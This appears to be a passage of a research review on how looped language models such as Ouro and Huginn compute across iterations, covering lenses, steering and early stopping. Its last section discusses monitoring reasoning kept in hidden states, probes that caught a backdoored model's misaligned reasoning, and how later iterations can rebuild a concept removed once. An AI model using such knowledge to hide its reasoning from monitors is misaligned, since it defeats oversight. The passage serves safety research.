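A single step can also take several iterations. Massoli and colleagues trained looped models to recall facts about invented people, such as their employer or city of birth. With 20,000 people and a loss only on the final iteration, a fact became almost fully readable about halfway through the loop in both four- and eight-iteration models. With 100,000 people, this took 94% of the four-iteration loop and 84% of the eight-iteration loop. But when the loss covered every iteration and each had its own readout, the facts were almost fully readable after the first iteration in all eight configurations tested, so the slow retrieval came from the training loss rather than the task.

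### Different speeds from the same weights

Wu and colleagues trained two-layer blocks to follow up to eight links through a ten-node graph, with a loss only on the final answer. Some models had eight iterations and others six. They applied the output head after each iteration and recorded how far the most common prediction had moved along the path. The table shows four of their training runs on eight-link questions:

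| Model | Nodes advanced at each iteration after the first |
|---|---|
| Eight iterations, run 1 | 1 every time |
| Eight iterations, run 5 | 2, 2, 2, 2, 0, 0, 0 |
| Eight iterations, run 11 | 1, 2, 2, 1, 1, 0, 0 |
| Six iterations, run 6 | 2, 2, 1, 1, 1 |

The steady walks of one and two nodes come from separately trained models, so training can find different procedures for the same task. Run 5 also went twice as fast as it needed to, so training doesn't always settle on the slowest sufficient speed. Only models such as the last two change speed within a run. In another run, the prediction hardly moved and then jumped seven nodes ahead (or three back) in a single iteration, which doesn't look like a walk. All these figures track the most common prediction over thousands of questions, so they may hide differences between individual questions.

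#### Steering a frozen block

Wu and colleagues then tested whether the hidden state determines how far the block moves. They froze the weights of the six-iteration model from the last row of the table. After the sixth iteration, when the state should contain the answer to an eight-link question, they applied a learned linear map to the state and ran the block once more.

The map changes each token's vector separately. It can't move information between tokens, so the block has to look up any link in the list. Without a map, the extra iteration moved one link beyond the answer in 48.2% of cases. With a map trained for one link, this rose to 99.6%, and with another trained for two links, the iteration moved two links in 98.2% of cases. The same weights can therefore make two different moves from the same starting state, depending on a fairly simple change to that state.

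The difference is partly in which positions the attention heads attend to. In three models chosen because their speed varied, Wu and colleagues copied the second layer's attention patterns from the two-link run into the one-link run, which raised two-link answers from 0.1% to 65.9%. The reverse copy raised one-link answers from 0.5% to 78.5%. Each run kept its own stored values, so changing the patterns alone was often, but not always, enough to change the move.

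The map seems to select among moves that the block has already learned. Wu and colleagues trained five pairs of models that differed only in their loss. One model in each pair had a loss on the final answer, and the other also had a loss on the node it should have reached after each earlier iteration. They then froze the models and trained new maps:

| Training loss | One link | Two links |
|---|---|---|
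| Final answer only | 66.5% | 50.5% |
| Every iteration | 100% | 13.2% |

Models trained to take one link at a time could hardly take two, even with a map trained for that purpose. Two blocks of the same design can therefore differ in which moves are easily accessible. The block may still be capable of taking two links at once, since a more flexible map might do better.

#### Repeated steering

If the block could carry out a clean one-link step, applying the one-link map before every extra iteration should continue the walk indefinitely. Instead, accuracy fell quickly:

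| Steered iterations in a row | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One link each | 99.6% | 93.6% | 57.9% | 20.5% | 9.7% |
| Two links each | 98.0% | 68.1% | 23.4% | 10.8% | 10.6% |

Guessing among ten nodes would succeed 10% of the time. Moving one link and then two succeeded in 65.3% of cases, and moving two and then one in 74.5%, although both should lead to the same node.

Wu and colleagues trained each map for a single extra iteration, so part of the decline may come from applying it to states unlike those it was trained on. They tested this with eight-node models and maps trained for repeated use over 16 iterations. Accuracy was 97.4% at iterations 9 to 16 but 35.1% at 17 to 32. Training for repetition therefore extended the range over which the step worked, but did not make it repeatable beyond that range.

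#### Passing a letter in Ouro

The same approach works to some extent in a language model. Wu and colleagues fine-tuned the larger Ouro model on stories in which ten people pass a letter to one another, with sentences such as "Alice passes the letter to Bob". The model had to name the person holding the letter after one to four transfers. They then froze the model and trained a linear map, applied before iterations 2 to 4, on questions with one to eight transfers.

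The model answered none of 256 eight-transfer questions correctly on its own and 251 with the map. Copying only the attention patterns of 16 heads at the fourth iteration from the steered run into the unsteered one gave 248 correct answers. Copying the patterns from the second iteration instead gave none, so the same heads evidently perform different functions at different iterations.

If the model follows all eight transfers in four iterations, it averages two per iteration. But it could take a shortcut, because when ten people pass a letter in a circle, eight transfers forward lead to the same person as two backward. The patching experiment in which a copied pattern made the model name the next person in the receiving story suggests that at least the last step goes forward, but it doesn't show how the model covers the first seven.

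*Cross-Loop Query Handoff* (2026) also notes that, apart from the test that moved patterns from iteration 2 to iteration 4, Wu and colleagues exchanged attention only between runs at the same iteration. To show that two iterations perform the same operation, researchers would need to move the relevant part of the state from a later iteration to an earlier one and see whether the operation happens sooner.

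### Planning in Sokoban

In the puzzle game Sokoban, a player pushes boxes onto targets on a grid with walls. Boxes can't be pulled, so a careless push can make a level unsolvable. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (Bush, Chung and colleagues, 2025) studies a recurrent network that learned the game from rewards alone. The network's shared block has three layers and runs three times before every move. Its hidden state has a vector for each square of the grid and carries over from one move to the next.

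Bush and colleagues trained probes to predict, for each square, whether the agent would later push a box off it and in which direction. Together these predictions form a plan of the routes. When they made the agent wait five moves before acting, which gave it 15 extra iterations, the decoded plan got steadily closer to what the agent later did. In individual levels, routes grew forward from boxes and backward from targets, several at a time, and the agent replaced routes that turned out to be blocked.

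They also changed the plan directly. In specially designed levels, they added vectors from the probes to the hidden state to make the agent take a longer route or push a box along one. This worked in 90% to 99% of cases for the agent's own route, depending on the layer, and in 56% to 81% for the box's route. Vectors from untrained probes worked about 30% of the time or less.

A plan that improves with each iteration could come from many unrelated operations. Taufeeque, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels*, looked for the algorithm in the weights of a similar network. They found parts of the hidden state that each store planned moves in one direction. The weights connecting these parts extend a planned route by one square, with separate sets for going forward from a box and backward from a target. When a route meets an obstacle, the same weights spread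 a negative signal back along it and erase its last few steps.

Two experiments support this account. Clearing the stored values in the 59 parts that hold routes cut the proportion of levels solved by 57.6%, compared with 10.5% for the other 37 parts. Clearing a random 37 of the route-holding parts still cut it by 41.3%, so the difference in number doesn't explain the gap. Taufeeque and colleagues also multiplied the route-extending weights by 1.4, which let the agent solve a 40 × 40 level after training only on 10 × 10 boards.

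This is the clearest case of a repeated procedure, because the rule is visible in the weights that every iteration uses. But the network's design makes such a rule likely. Its layers are convolutional, so each square receives information mainly from its neighbours, and a route can hardly grow except one square at a time. Attention in a transformer, by contrast, can connect distant positions directly.

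One iteration is also closer to one round of a search than to one step of the plan, because it passes through three layers and extends many routes from both ends. *Not All Thinking is Created Equal* (2026) describes something similar in a transformer that solves graph problems. The model's recurrent state tracks the nodes reachable so far, and its attention heads can explore several of them in parallel. On problems with 7 to 12 links, this parallel search is faster than following one link at a time. Someone who looked only for the nodes on the correct path could miss the procedure, even though every iteration repeats it.

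### Running past the trained number of iterations

If the block has learned a reusable step, extra iterations should take the procedure further. There is no reason to expect this from a deep network trained at a particular depth. Zhang and colleagues tested models whose training allowed about eight iterations for a sequence of 32 rearrangements. The average accuracy over all positions was:

| Iterations | 4 | 8 | 12 | 16 | 24 | 32 | 48 |
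|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 38% | 69% | 95% | 97% | 91% | 85% | 78% |

The extra iterations solved the later positions, as the repeated-procedure view predicts. But accuracy then fell, so the block doesn't reliably preserve a finished answer. Models with more generous training schedules were more stable. Zhang and colleagues also avoided most of the decline by stopping after n/v iterations, where n is the length of the input and v is the frontier's speed measured on the training lengths. This rule works only if the speed stays about the same on longer inputs.

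Tests on longer inputs show how exactly the step repeats. Zhang and colleagues trained four models to compute running parities on strings of up to 32 bits, with one iteration per bit. Two of them still got at least 96% of 128-bit strings completely right, but none got any 256-bit string right. In Wu and colleagues' parity models, the iteration at which the right answer appeared drifted by 0.6 to 1.3 iterations per 100 bits. This is very close to one bit per iteration, but the error accumulates. On strings of 101 to 500 bits, accuracy at the expected iteration averaged only 35% to 45%.

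Comparing shared with separate weights gives a less clear result. Zhang and colleagues trained networks with 12 layer applications, dividing the layers into between 1 and 12 groups that each shared weights. When the total number of parameters was fixed, networks with three or more groups never learned the task with 60 rearrangements, while networks with fewer groups did. When the layer width was fixed instead, networks with separate weights learned the task and often did slightly better than those with shared weights. Sharing weights therefore helps most when parameters are scarce, and learning a step-by-step task doesn't always require it.

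The evidence favours a learned, reusable procedure, at least in small models trained on tasks made up of identical steps. The deep-network view doesn't explain why extra iterations solve later positions, or why models keep their ability when training changes their speed. But its claim that the boundary between iterations has no special status is correct. Depending on the training, one iteration can cover several links, one link or only part of a lookup, and the amount of work per iteration can change within a run. A high attribution score for iteration 5 therefore can't be assigned to the fifth step of a task until a probe or patching experiment has located that step in the same model.

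## What do successive iterations do in language models?

Ordinary text, unlike a chain-following task, rarely has known intermediate answers, so work on language models began with simple arithmetic. In *Latent Chain-of-Thought?*, Lu, Yang and colleagues (2025) asked whether Huginn works through intermediate steps internally when it must answer immediately. Ordinary language models often write out such steps, called a chain of thought, before answering.

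### Looking for hidden steps in Huginn

Lu and colleagues prompted Huginn to give only the final answer to questions that each combined three one-digit numbers, as in (9 + 8) × 2. With 16 iterations, the model got 19% right. For the main test, they kept 67 questions that it answered correctly and whose intermediate and final results were different single digits. In 2 × 3 + 1, for example, the intermediate result is 6 and the final result is 7. If the model works in steps, 6 should become a likely prediction before 7 does.

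Lu and colleagues read the states with the logit lens and with a "coda lens", which runs Huginn's two read-out layers before the output head. Both results rose quickly in rank over the first few iterations, with the final result ahead. Around the sixth iteration, the order reversed in most examples. They suggest the model might be re-evaluating its answer at that point, but did not investigate further.

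The two lenses often gave different readings of the same state. After the core's fourth layer, the logit lens gave unrelated words such as "friendships" and "impulse", while the coda lens gave digits. After the first layer, the logit lens gave many digits and the coda lens gave words such as "answer". A step missing from one reading might therefore appear in another. Huginn may also be able to answer the 67 questions without an intermediate step, since it failed most of the others. Lu and colleagues conclude only that they found little evidence of a hidden chain.

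Extra iterations were also a poor substitute for written steps. On GSM8K, accuracy without written steps rose from 3.1% at 4 iterations to 4.9% at 32, and did not improve further with up to 256. With written steps and 64 iterations, accuracy was 24.9% under the same strict scoring.

### The same stages in every iteration

Later work looked at what kind of processing each layer does, which can be studied without knowing the correct intermediate answers. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* compares the smaller Ouro model, Huginn, a Parcae model and a version of Llama converted to loop. It treats each model's state after 128 iterations as an approximate fixed point and measures how far earlier states are from it. The states of Huginn, Parcae and the converted Llama approach this point quickly, while Ouro's keep drifting.

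The paper proves that a layer's attention pattern changes between iterations by at most a constant times the change in the layer's input, so the attention patterns must settle as the states do. It also measures how evenly each layer's positions spread their attention over earlier ones. This measure rises and falls over the depth of an ordinary transformer, and in looped models it does so within every iteration.

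Ouro's pattern resembles that of Llama models, although Ouro was trained as a looped model from the start. One iteration of Ouro therefore looks more like a complete pass through an ordinary transformer than like a quarter of one. Its logit-lens accuracy on a multiple-choice science test supports this, because accuracy rises towards the end of each iteration. In later iterations it first falls, as the early layers move the state away from a form the output head can decode. Huginn's pattern matches none of the ordinary models in the comparison. The paper attributes this to the normalisation in each of Huginn's layers.

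Individual attention heads also behave similarly from one iteration to the next. *Monitoring latent reasoning in looped language models* (Olszowiec, Tomaszewska and colleagues, 2026) studied eight looped models and described each head in the block's last layer by eight statistics, such as how much it attends to the previous token. Between iterations, a head's statistics changed on average by less than half the typical difference between two heads.

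This is compatible with the letter-passing experiment, in which the same Ouro heads had different effects at the second and fourth iterations. The eight statistics describe how far back and how broadly a head attends, not which word it attends to, so a head can look up a different name at each iteration and still have the same statistics.

#### Running for more iterations than in training

When Ouro runs for many more iterations than in training, its attention pattern drifts from the usual one. *A Mechanistic Analysis* tests whether a settling state keeps the pattern steady by training small Parcae-style models in which one number sets how much of the old state carries over. Training used at most 16 iterations. With the number at 0.25, predictions and attention patterns stayed steady well beyond 16. At 1, the state kept growing, predictions got worse after 16 iterations, and the attention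 pattern drifted.

The paper also examines untrained models with different arrangements of normalisation layers. Input injection made the state settle in most of them, but not in those with Ouro's arrangement. The lack of injection may therefore not be the only reason Ouro's state drifts and its backward signal grows.

### The Jacobian lens

The logit lens works only if the output head can decode an intermediate state. The Jacobian lens, which Gurnee and colleagues introduced for ordinary transformers in 2026, first converts the state into the form it would take later in the network. Wang and Reid extended it to looped models.

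To build a lens, they choose a source node v and a later target node t in the unrolled graph. For a single text, the derivative of the target state with respect to the source state is a Jacobian, the product of the Jacobians of all the layers in between. The lens is the average of this derivative over many texts:

J_{v→t} = average of ∂h_t/∂h_v.

Multiplying the source state by this matrix and applying the output head gives a ranking of words. If the matrix were the identity, the result would be the logit lens. Wang and Reid used their adapter to average over 1,000 passages of 128 tokens.

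Averaging limits how far before its target the lens works. Suppose a unit change in the source changes one number in the target state by 2 for half of the texts and by −2 for the other half. The derivative is large for every text, but its average is 0. In Huginn, the lens becomes unreliable more than about two iterations before its target, although Merin found that the backward signal shrinks by only about 12% per iteration. Wang and Reid therefore built several lenses, each with its target at the end of a different iteration.

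A lens also gives each word a direction in the source state. Adding, removing or swapping these directions changes the concepts in the state, so one can test whether the model uses the concepts the lens reads.

#### Ouro rebuilds its concepts

One of their prompts for the larger Ouro model, "Fact: The currency used in the country shaped like a boot is", doesn't name Italy. In the middle layers of the first iteration, the lens gave words such as "boots", "footwear" and "shoe". In the second iteration, it gave "Italy", which remained readable in the third and fourth.

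Other prompts took fewer or more iterations. When the prompt asked for the capital of the country where the Eiffel Tower stands, "Paris" was the top word by the end of the first iteration. For 47 + 38, the answer settled only in the fourth, although "eighty" was readable at the end of the second. These examples are hand-picked, but they suggest that answers to harder questions settle later.

When a lens converted the state from the second iteration's middle layers to the third's, Italy was only about a tenth as strong as in the third iteration's real state, and it did not stand out from control words. If Italy simply stayed in the state once Ouro had computed it, the lens should have carried it across. In Qwen3.6-27B, an ordinary transformer, a lens covering a similar number of layers did carry it across.

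Wang and Reid's explanation is that Ouro's loss at every iteration makes each one convert its results into a next-token prediction, so the next iteration has to recompute the concept. The lens result alone doesn't prove this, because the concept could pass from one iteration to the next in a form that varies from text to text, which an average derivative would miss.

#### Huginn recomputes them from the input

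In Huginn, concepts remain readable for much longer. For the prompt "Fact: The capital city of the country famous for sushi is", "Tokyo" was the top word at the second and third iterations. Lenses with later targets also ranked it first at iterations 7, 10, 11, 14 and 15.

Huginn could be storing Tokyo in its hidden state or working the answer out again from the injected input. To test this, Wang and Reid weakened the injection partway through the loop. At a quarter of its normal strength or less, the predicted next token changed for all eight prompts, even when they weakened the injection only in the last four of 16 iterations. When they removed the injection completely from the eighth iteration onward, the answer's median rank fell from 11 to 2,749 in one iteration and then to about 40,000, which is no better than chance.

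Those results could reflect general damage, since Huginn never runs without its input in training. A second test avoids this problem by replacing the injected input with that of another prompt of the same length that differed in one word. The output changed to the new prompt's answer in all 30 configurations, even when the swap came as late as the twelfth iteration. The old answer faded within about two iterations, and the new one came close to the top within about four. Huginn therefore keeps a concept available mainly by recomputing it, with a memory of about two iterations.

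Olszowiec and colleagues found a related difference when they added random noise to the starting state of eight models. Five of the models, four versions of Ouro and a converted Qwen model called LoopUS, receive the prompt only at the start. They produced broken or unrelated text when the noise was four times as large as the state. The other three, Huginn, Parcae and a converted OLMo model called Rec-OLMo, receive the prompt at every iteration and tolerated noise fifty times as large. The comparison is uneven because the starting state contains the prompt in the first group and is already random in the second. But it confirms that the second group depends very little on where the loop starts.

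#### How far an intervention reaches

Wang and Reid also exchanged one concept for another, such as one country for another, and counted how often the model gave the answer that fits the new concept. For Huginn, a "window" is the short stretch of iterations before a lens's target:

| Model | Where they exchanged the concept | Answers that switched |
|---|---|---|
| Ouro | Iterations 2, 3 and 4 | 38% |
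| Ouro | Iteration 2 only | 21% |
| Ouro | Iteration 3 only | 29% |
| Ouro | Iteration 4 only | 25% |
| Huginn | Last three windows | 13% |
| Huginn | Last window only | 13% |
| Huginn | Second-to-last window only | 3% |

Changing only the second iteration of Ouro often worked at first. In the trials that eventually failed, the new answer had a median rank of 7 at the end of that iteration, but by the end of the fourth, the new answer had dropped to 44 and the original was back at the top. This is the best evidence that later iterations rebuild the original concept. By contrast, changes to the fourth iteration failed because the original answer was already at the top and the change raised the new one only to a median rank of 11.

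Huginn's low scores are partly due to its limited ability, since it answered only 44% of the unaltered questions correctly. The 3% for the earlier window may also be because the model recomputed the original concept, or because the lens direction no longer matched the concept by the time later iterations read it.

Wang and Reid also tested replacing a concept and introducing a new one. When they replaced a concept that the model was about to name, Huginn ranked the replacement among its top five words in 98% of cases, and Ouro in 80%. When they inserted a concept unrelated to what the model was computing and asked about it, Ouro ranked it first in 31% of cases, while Huginn named none of 97 such concepts. Wang and Reid link this difference to Ouro's training with a loss at every iteration, but Ouro is the only model in the comparison trained this way, and it also differs from the others in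 many other respects.

#### Content that only seems to accumulate

A lens detects fewer concepts in states further from its target, so an uneven set of lenses can create a false trend. Suppose the state at every iteration contains 40 readable concepts, but the number a lens detects halves with each iteration of distance from its target. If four successive iterations are 3, 2, 1 and 0 iterations from the nearest target, the lenses will detect 5, 10, 20 and 40 concepts. The model would seem to be accumulating concepts, although every state contains the same number.

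Wang and Reid ran into this problem with Huginn. They first used lenses for only four of the 16 iterations, and the number of readable concepts rose steadily through the loop. On one prompt, they counted 638 concepts in total, and 32 layers had none. When they used a target at the end of every iteration, they counted 1,622 in the same hidden states, every layer had some, and the count was roughly flat over the middle of the loop.

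The distance between a lens and its target also affects how similar the iterations look. In Ouro, when every lens targeted the final output, two runs of the same layer were no more alike than any two nodes. The similarity was clear when Wang and Reid instead compared lenses that were equally far from their own targets. In Huginn, the lenses for the eighth and twelfth iterations had a cosine similarity of 0.9991, so the block has almost the same average effect at both points. We would expect this once the state has settled, whether or not each iteration performs a step of an algorithm.

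### When is the answer decided?

Olszowiec and colleagues call a token decided at the first iteration after which the model's top prediction stays the same. The table gives the share of tokens decided at the first iteration in answers to MATH problems, together with accuracy and calibration results from a separate test:

| Model | Iterations run | Decided at iteration 1 | Accuracy: first | Best | Last | Calibration error: first | Last |
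|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ouro, 1.4 billion | 6 | 82% | 0.534 | 0.605 | 0.580 | 0.181 | 0.087 |
| Ouro, 2.6 billion | 6 | 89% | 0.561 | 0.604 | 0.602 | 0.164 | 0.080 |
| Ouro-Thinking, 1.4 billion | 6 | 83% | 0.484 | 0.505 | 0.463 | 0.132 | 0.181 |
| Ouro-Thinking, 2.6 billion | 6 | 90% | 0.476 | 0.486 | 0.452 | 0.136 | 0.213 |
| LoopUS | 20 | 34% | 0.240 | 0.421 | 0.420 | 0.375 | 0.096 |
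| Parcae | 8 | 90% | 0.368 | 0.404 | 0.402 | 0.054 | 0.060 |
| Rec-OLMo | 16 | 88% | 0.437 | 0.455 | 0.453 | 0.086 | 0.083 |
| Huginn | 16 | 42% | 0.454 | 0.622 | 0.620 | 0.117 | 0.079 |

Six of the eight models decide most tokens at the first iteration, and LoopUS decides nearly all of them by the second. Only Huginn works gradually, taking 8 to 11 iterations to decide 90% of tokens.

These figures are for single tokens, not whole solutions. Most words in a written answer are easy to predict from the words before them, so the average can be early even if a few important tokens need every iteration, as the answer to 47 + 38 did in Ouro. Averaging may also explain why problem difficulty seemed to make no difference. The number of times the top prediction changed per token differed by less than 0.08 between the easiest and hardest MATH problems in every model.

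#### Why the scores keep changing

In Ouro, Parcae and Rec-OLMo, 73% to 88% of the change in the output probabilities came after the predicted token had stopped changing. Luo and Yu (2026), in *Prediction Dynamics in Depth-Recurrent Language Models*, explain how the probabilities can change this much without changing the predicted token.

Suppose that a model gives answers A, B and C the scores 5, 3 and 0 partway through the loop, and 6, 3.5 and 3 at the end. The changes in B's and C's scores differ by 2.5, which is more than A's initial lead of 2 over B, so the size of the changes alone couldn't rule out a new top answer. But A stayed on top because C, which gained the most, started 5 behind, and B gained less than A.

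Luo and Yu measured how much this matters in Huginn and the smaller Ouro, using 32 questions from each of two multiple-choice benchmarks. They compared a test based on the size of the changes, ignoring any shift common to all answers, with one that checks whether each competing answer actually caught up with the leading one. On average, the second test identified the answer as safe earlier, by 22% to 34% of the full loop (7 to 10 of Huginn's 32 iterations, or a little more than one of Ouro's four). The comparison requires the final scores, so it can't serve as a stopping rule, but it explains why a rule that waits for the scores to settle can wait too long. Luo and Yu also note that an answer can match the final one and still be wrong.

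### Is the last iteration the best?

Olszowiec and colleagues measured how accurately each iteration predicts the next token in the prompt, where the correct token is known. This does not test how well it solves a problem. They also measured calibration error, the average gap between a model's confidence and its accuracy. A model that is right 70% of the time when it is 90% confident has a gap of 20 percentage points.

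The two base Ouro models predicted best at the third or fourth iteration. They were trained with four iterations and normally stop there, so their best iteration is at or near their usual last one. Their predictions got worse over the two extra iterations in this experiment. For the models with input injection, accuracy rose and then levelled off. Huginn made 95% of its gain by the eighth to tenth iteration.

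In the Ouro-Thinking models, which had further training on reasoning, the last iteration was less accurate and less well calibrated than the first, and it changed more predictions from correct to wrong than from wrong to correct. In Olszowiec and colleagues' results, the smaller Thinking model was most accurate at the fifth iteration on two of the five datasets, although they write that these models get worse with every iteration. Reasoning training may focus on writing solutions, so a model that becomes worse at predicting the wording of a question doesn't necessarily reason less well.

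For 3% to 11% of prompt tokens, an earlier iteration made the correct prediction but the last one didn't. Taking a majority vote over the iterations never beat the best single iteration, so selecting the correct iteration would require some other method.

### Stopping early

If later iterations rarely change the prediction, a model could save computation by skipping them. Ouro's exit gate is a trained way of doing this. After each iteration, the gate estimates the probability e_t of stopping there, given that the model hasn't stopped already. The overall probability of stopping at iteration t is therefore

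q_t = (1 − e_1)(1 − e_2) ⋯ (1 − e_{t−1}) · e_t,

and the last iteration receives whatever probability remains.

Wang and Reid found average stopping probabilities of 0.03, 0.14, 0.34 and 0.49 for the four iterations of the larger Ouro. They take this as a sign that the work is mostly complete by the third iteration. The stopping probabilities agree only loosely with how much the predictions change, because the gate assigns about half of the probability to the fourth iteration, which changes the top prediction for only about 8% of tokens.

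Olszowiec and colleagues found that Ouro's gates fire 3.2 to 4.1 iterations after the token is decided, but this delay depends on the stopping rule. They count the gate as firing once e_t stays above 0.5. Wang and Reid's averages imply that e_t is only about 0.34/0.83 = 0.41 at the third iteration, so this rule would not stop there. A rule that adds up the stopping probabilities would stop there, because their sum has reached 0.51. In addition, the fourth iteration's share in training doesn't depend on the gate's output there, so training does little to make the gate fire at that point. The delay in LoopUS is harder to explain in these ways. Its training allowed up to 20 iterations, and its gate fired at 18.7 on average, although the token was decided at about 2.

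#### Gates and simpler rules

*Adaptive Depth in Looped Transformers* (Popescu, Sáez de Ocáriz Borde and Liò, 2026) compared learned gates with simple rules, such as stopping when the top answer is far enough ahead of the second. In training, a gate also sets how much the loss at each iteration counts. A gate might therefore perform badly because it selects poorly among good states, or because its weighting of the loss led to poor states.

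To separate the two, Popescu and colleagues trained small six-iteration models on arithmetic, some with a gate and others with fixed loss weights that favoured early iterations. With fixed loss weights, the simple rule reached 99% accuracy after an average of about 1.6 iterations. Models trained with a linear gate and the same preference for early iterations needed 2.8 to reach 95% and never reached 98%. They then froze the models and trained new gates. These worked well on the models trained with fixed loss weights but brought no improvement on the models originally trained with a gate. The problem was therefore mostly in the states, not in the gate's ability to choose between them.

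On the released Ouro models, the gate and the simple rules performed about equally well. Across 12 combinations of model and test, the best simple rule was more accurate than the gate in five, used fewer iterations in seven, and did both in three. On four tests, the gate sped up the smaller Ouro model by a factor of 1.24 to 1.58 and lowered its accuracy by 0.5 to 1.6 percentage points.

Popescu and colleagues used multiple-choice tests, so stopping early couldn't affect later text. Olszowiec and colleagues note a related limit in their own study, where every token follows text that the model wrote with all its iterations. A model that stopped early might make small mistakes that lead to others as it writes, so the early decisions in their study don't yet show that it would give the same answers.

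#### The readout blind spot

A model can also seem able to stop early because its later iterations do almost nothing. Sharma and Vu (2026), in *Dense Supervision Is Not Enough*, trace one case to the normalisation before the output head, which removes the length of the hidden state. Even a loss at every iteration therefore does not directly control that length, and the length can keep growing if nothing in the loop resets it.

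As the state vector gets longer, each update changes its direction less. An update of length 5 at right angles to a state of length 10 turns it by about 27 degrees, but the same update turns a state of length 10,000 by 0.03 degrees. The output head uses only the state's direction, so further iterations hardly change the prediction.

Sharma and Vu trained models with 44 million and 129 million parameters, using four iterations and computing a loss after each. With normalisation only before the output head, the final states reached average lengths of about 39,000 and 56,000. Adding a penalty on length kept these lengths at 17 and 22 and improved the models' predictions. The models with very long states could stop after one iteration with less than a 1% loss in quality because the other three iterations had added almost nothing. This made their speedup look like the best in the comparison.

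Ouro rescales its state between iterations, so this particular problem shouldn't affect it. But the result shows that judging a stopping rule requires comparing the early prediction with the model's own final prediction, and that final prediction with the one from a model that uses its iterations well.

### Monitoring reasoning that is never written down

Developers can read a model's written chain of thought for signs that it is pursuing a harmful goal or relying on something it doesn't admit. This doesn't work for reasoning that stays in the hidden state. According to the title of a September 2026 forum post cited in *On the Chain-of-Thought Monitorability of Looped Language Models* (2026), chain-of-thought monitoring was less robust for deep recurrent models than for ordinary ones in one setting.

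*Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) describes two alternatives: training probes on the hidden states or translating the states back into text. It cites a study by Ramjee in which probes detected misaligned reasoning even when the output looked aligned. The model in that study reasoned by feeding hidden states back as inputs instead of words, and it had a backdoor, a planted behaviour. Probes need labelled examples, which are much easier to obtain for a planted behaviour than for an unknown one.

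Ouro's states are easiest to read at the end of each iteration, where the logit lens gives the next token an average probability of more than 0.6. But these readings show only what the model is about to write, not how it got there. In the boot riddle, the country became readable in the middle layers, where the logit lens matches the next token at only 1% to 7% of positions. A monitor for Ouro would therefore need to read states within iterations as well as between them.

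Another version of the riddle asked which currency the boot-shaped country used before 2002. Ouro correctly answered the lira, and "Italy" became more common in its readings over the four iterations while "euro" declined after the second. Huginn wrongly answered the euro, and words for the country hardly appeared in its readings at any layer. This suggests that Huginn never identified the country and instead relied on the link between 2002 and the euro.

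However, an empty reading from the Jacobian lens doesn't show that a concept is absent. The lens measures how a state influences the current prediction, so it misses information that the model represents but isn't using yet. When Wang and Reid asked models to bring a particular concept to mind, the concept was no more readable than control words in any of the three models. This result doesn't show whether the models failed to represent the concept or represented it without using it yet. For the same reason, the lens could miss a plan that would affect only later text.

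Acting on a reading is also harder in a looped model. Ouro's later iterations can rebuild a single concept removed from the second iteration, so a safeguard that removed a dangerous concept only once might have no effect. Further training could also cause problems for a monitor. Wang and Reid found mostly the same patterns in the larger Ouro-Thinking model as in the original, but they built new lenses for it, so their result doesn't show whether lenses built for the original model would still work after that training. Applying the old lenses to the new model would test this.
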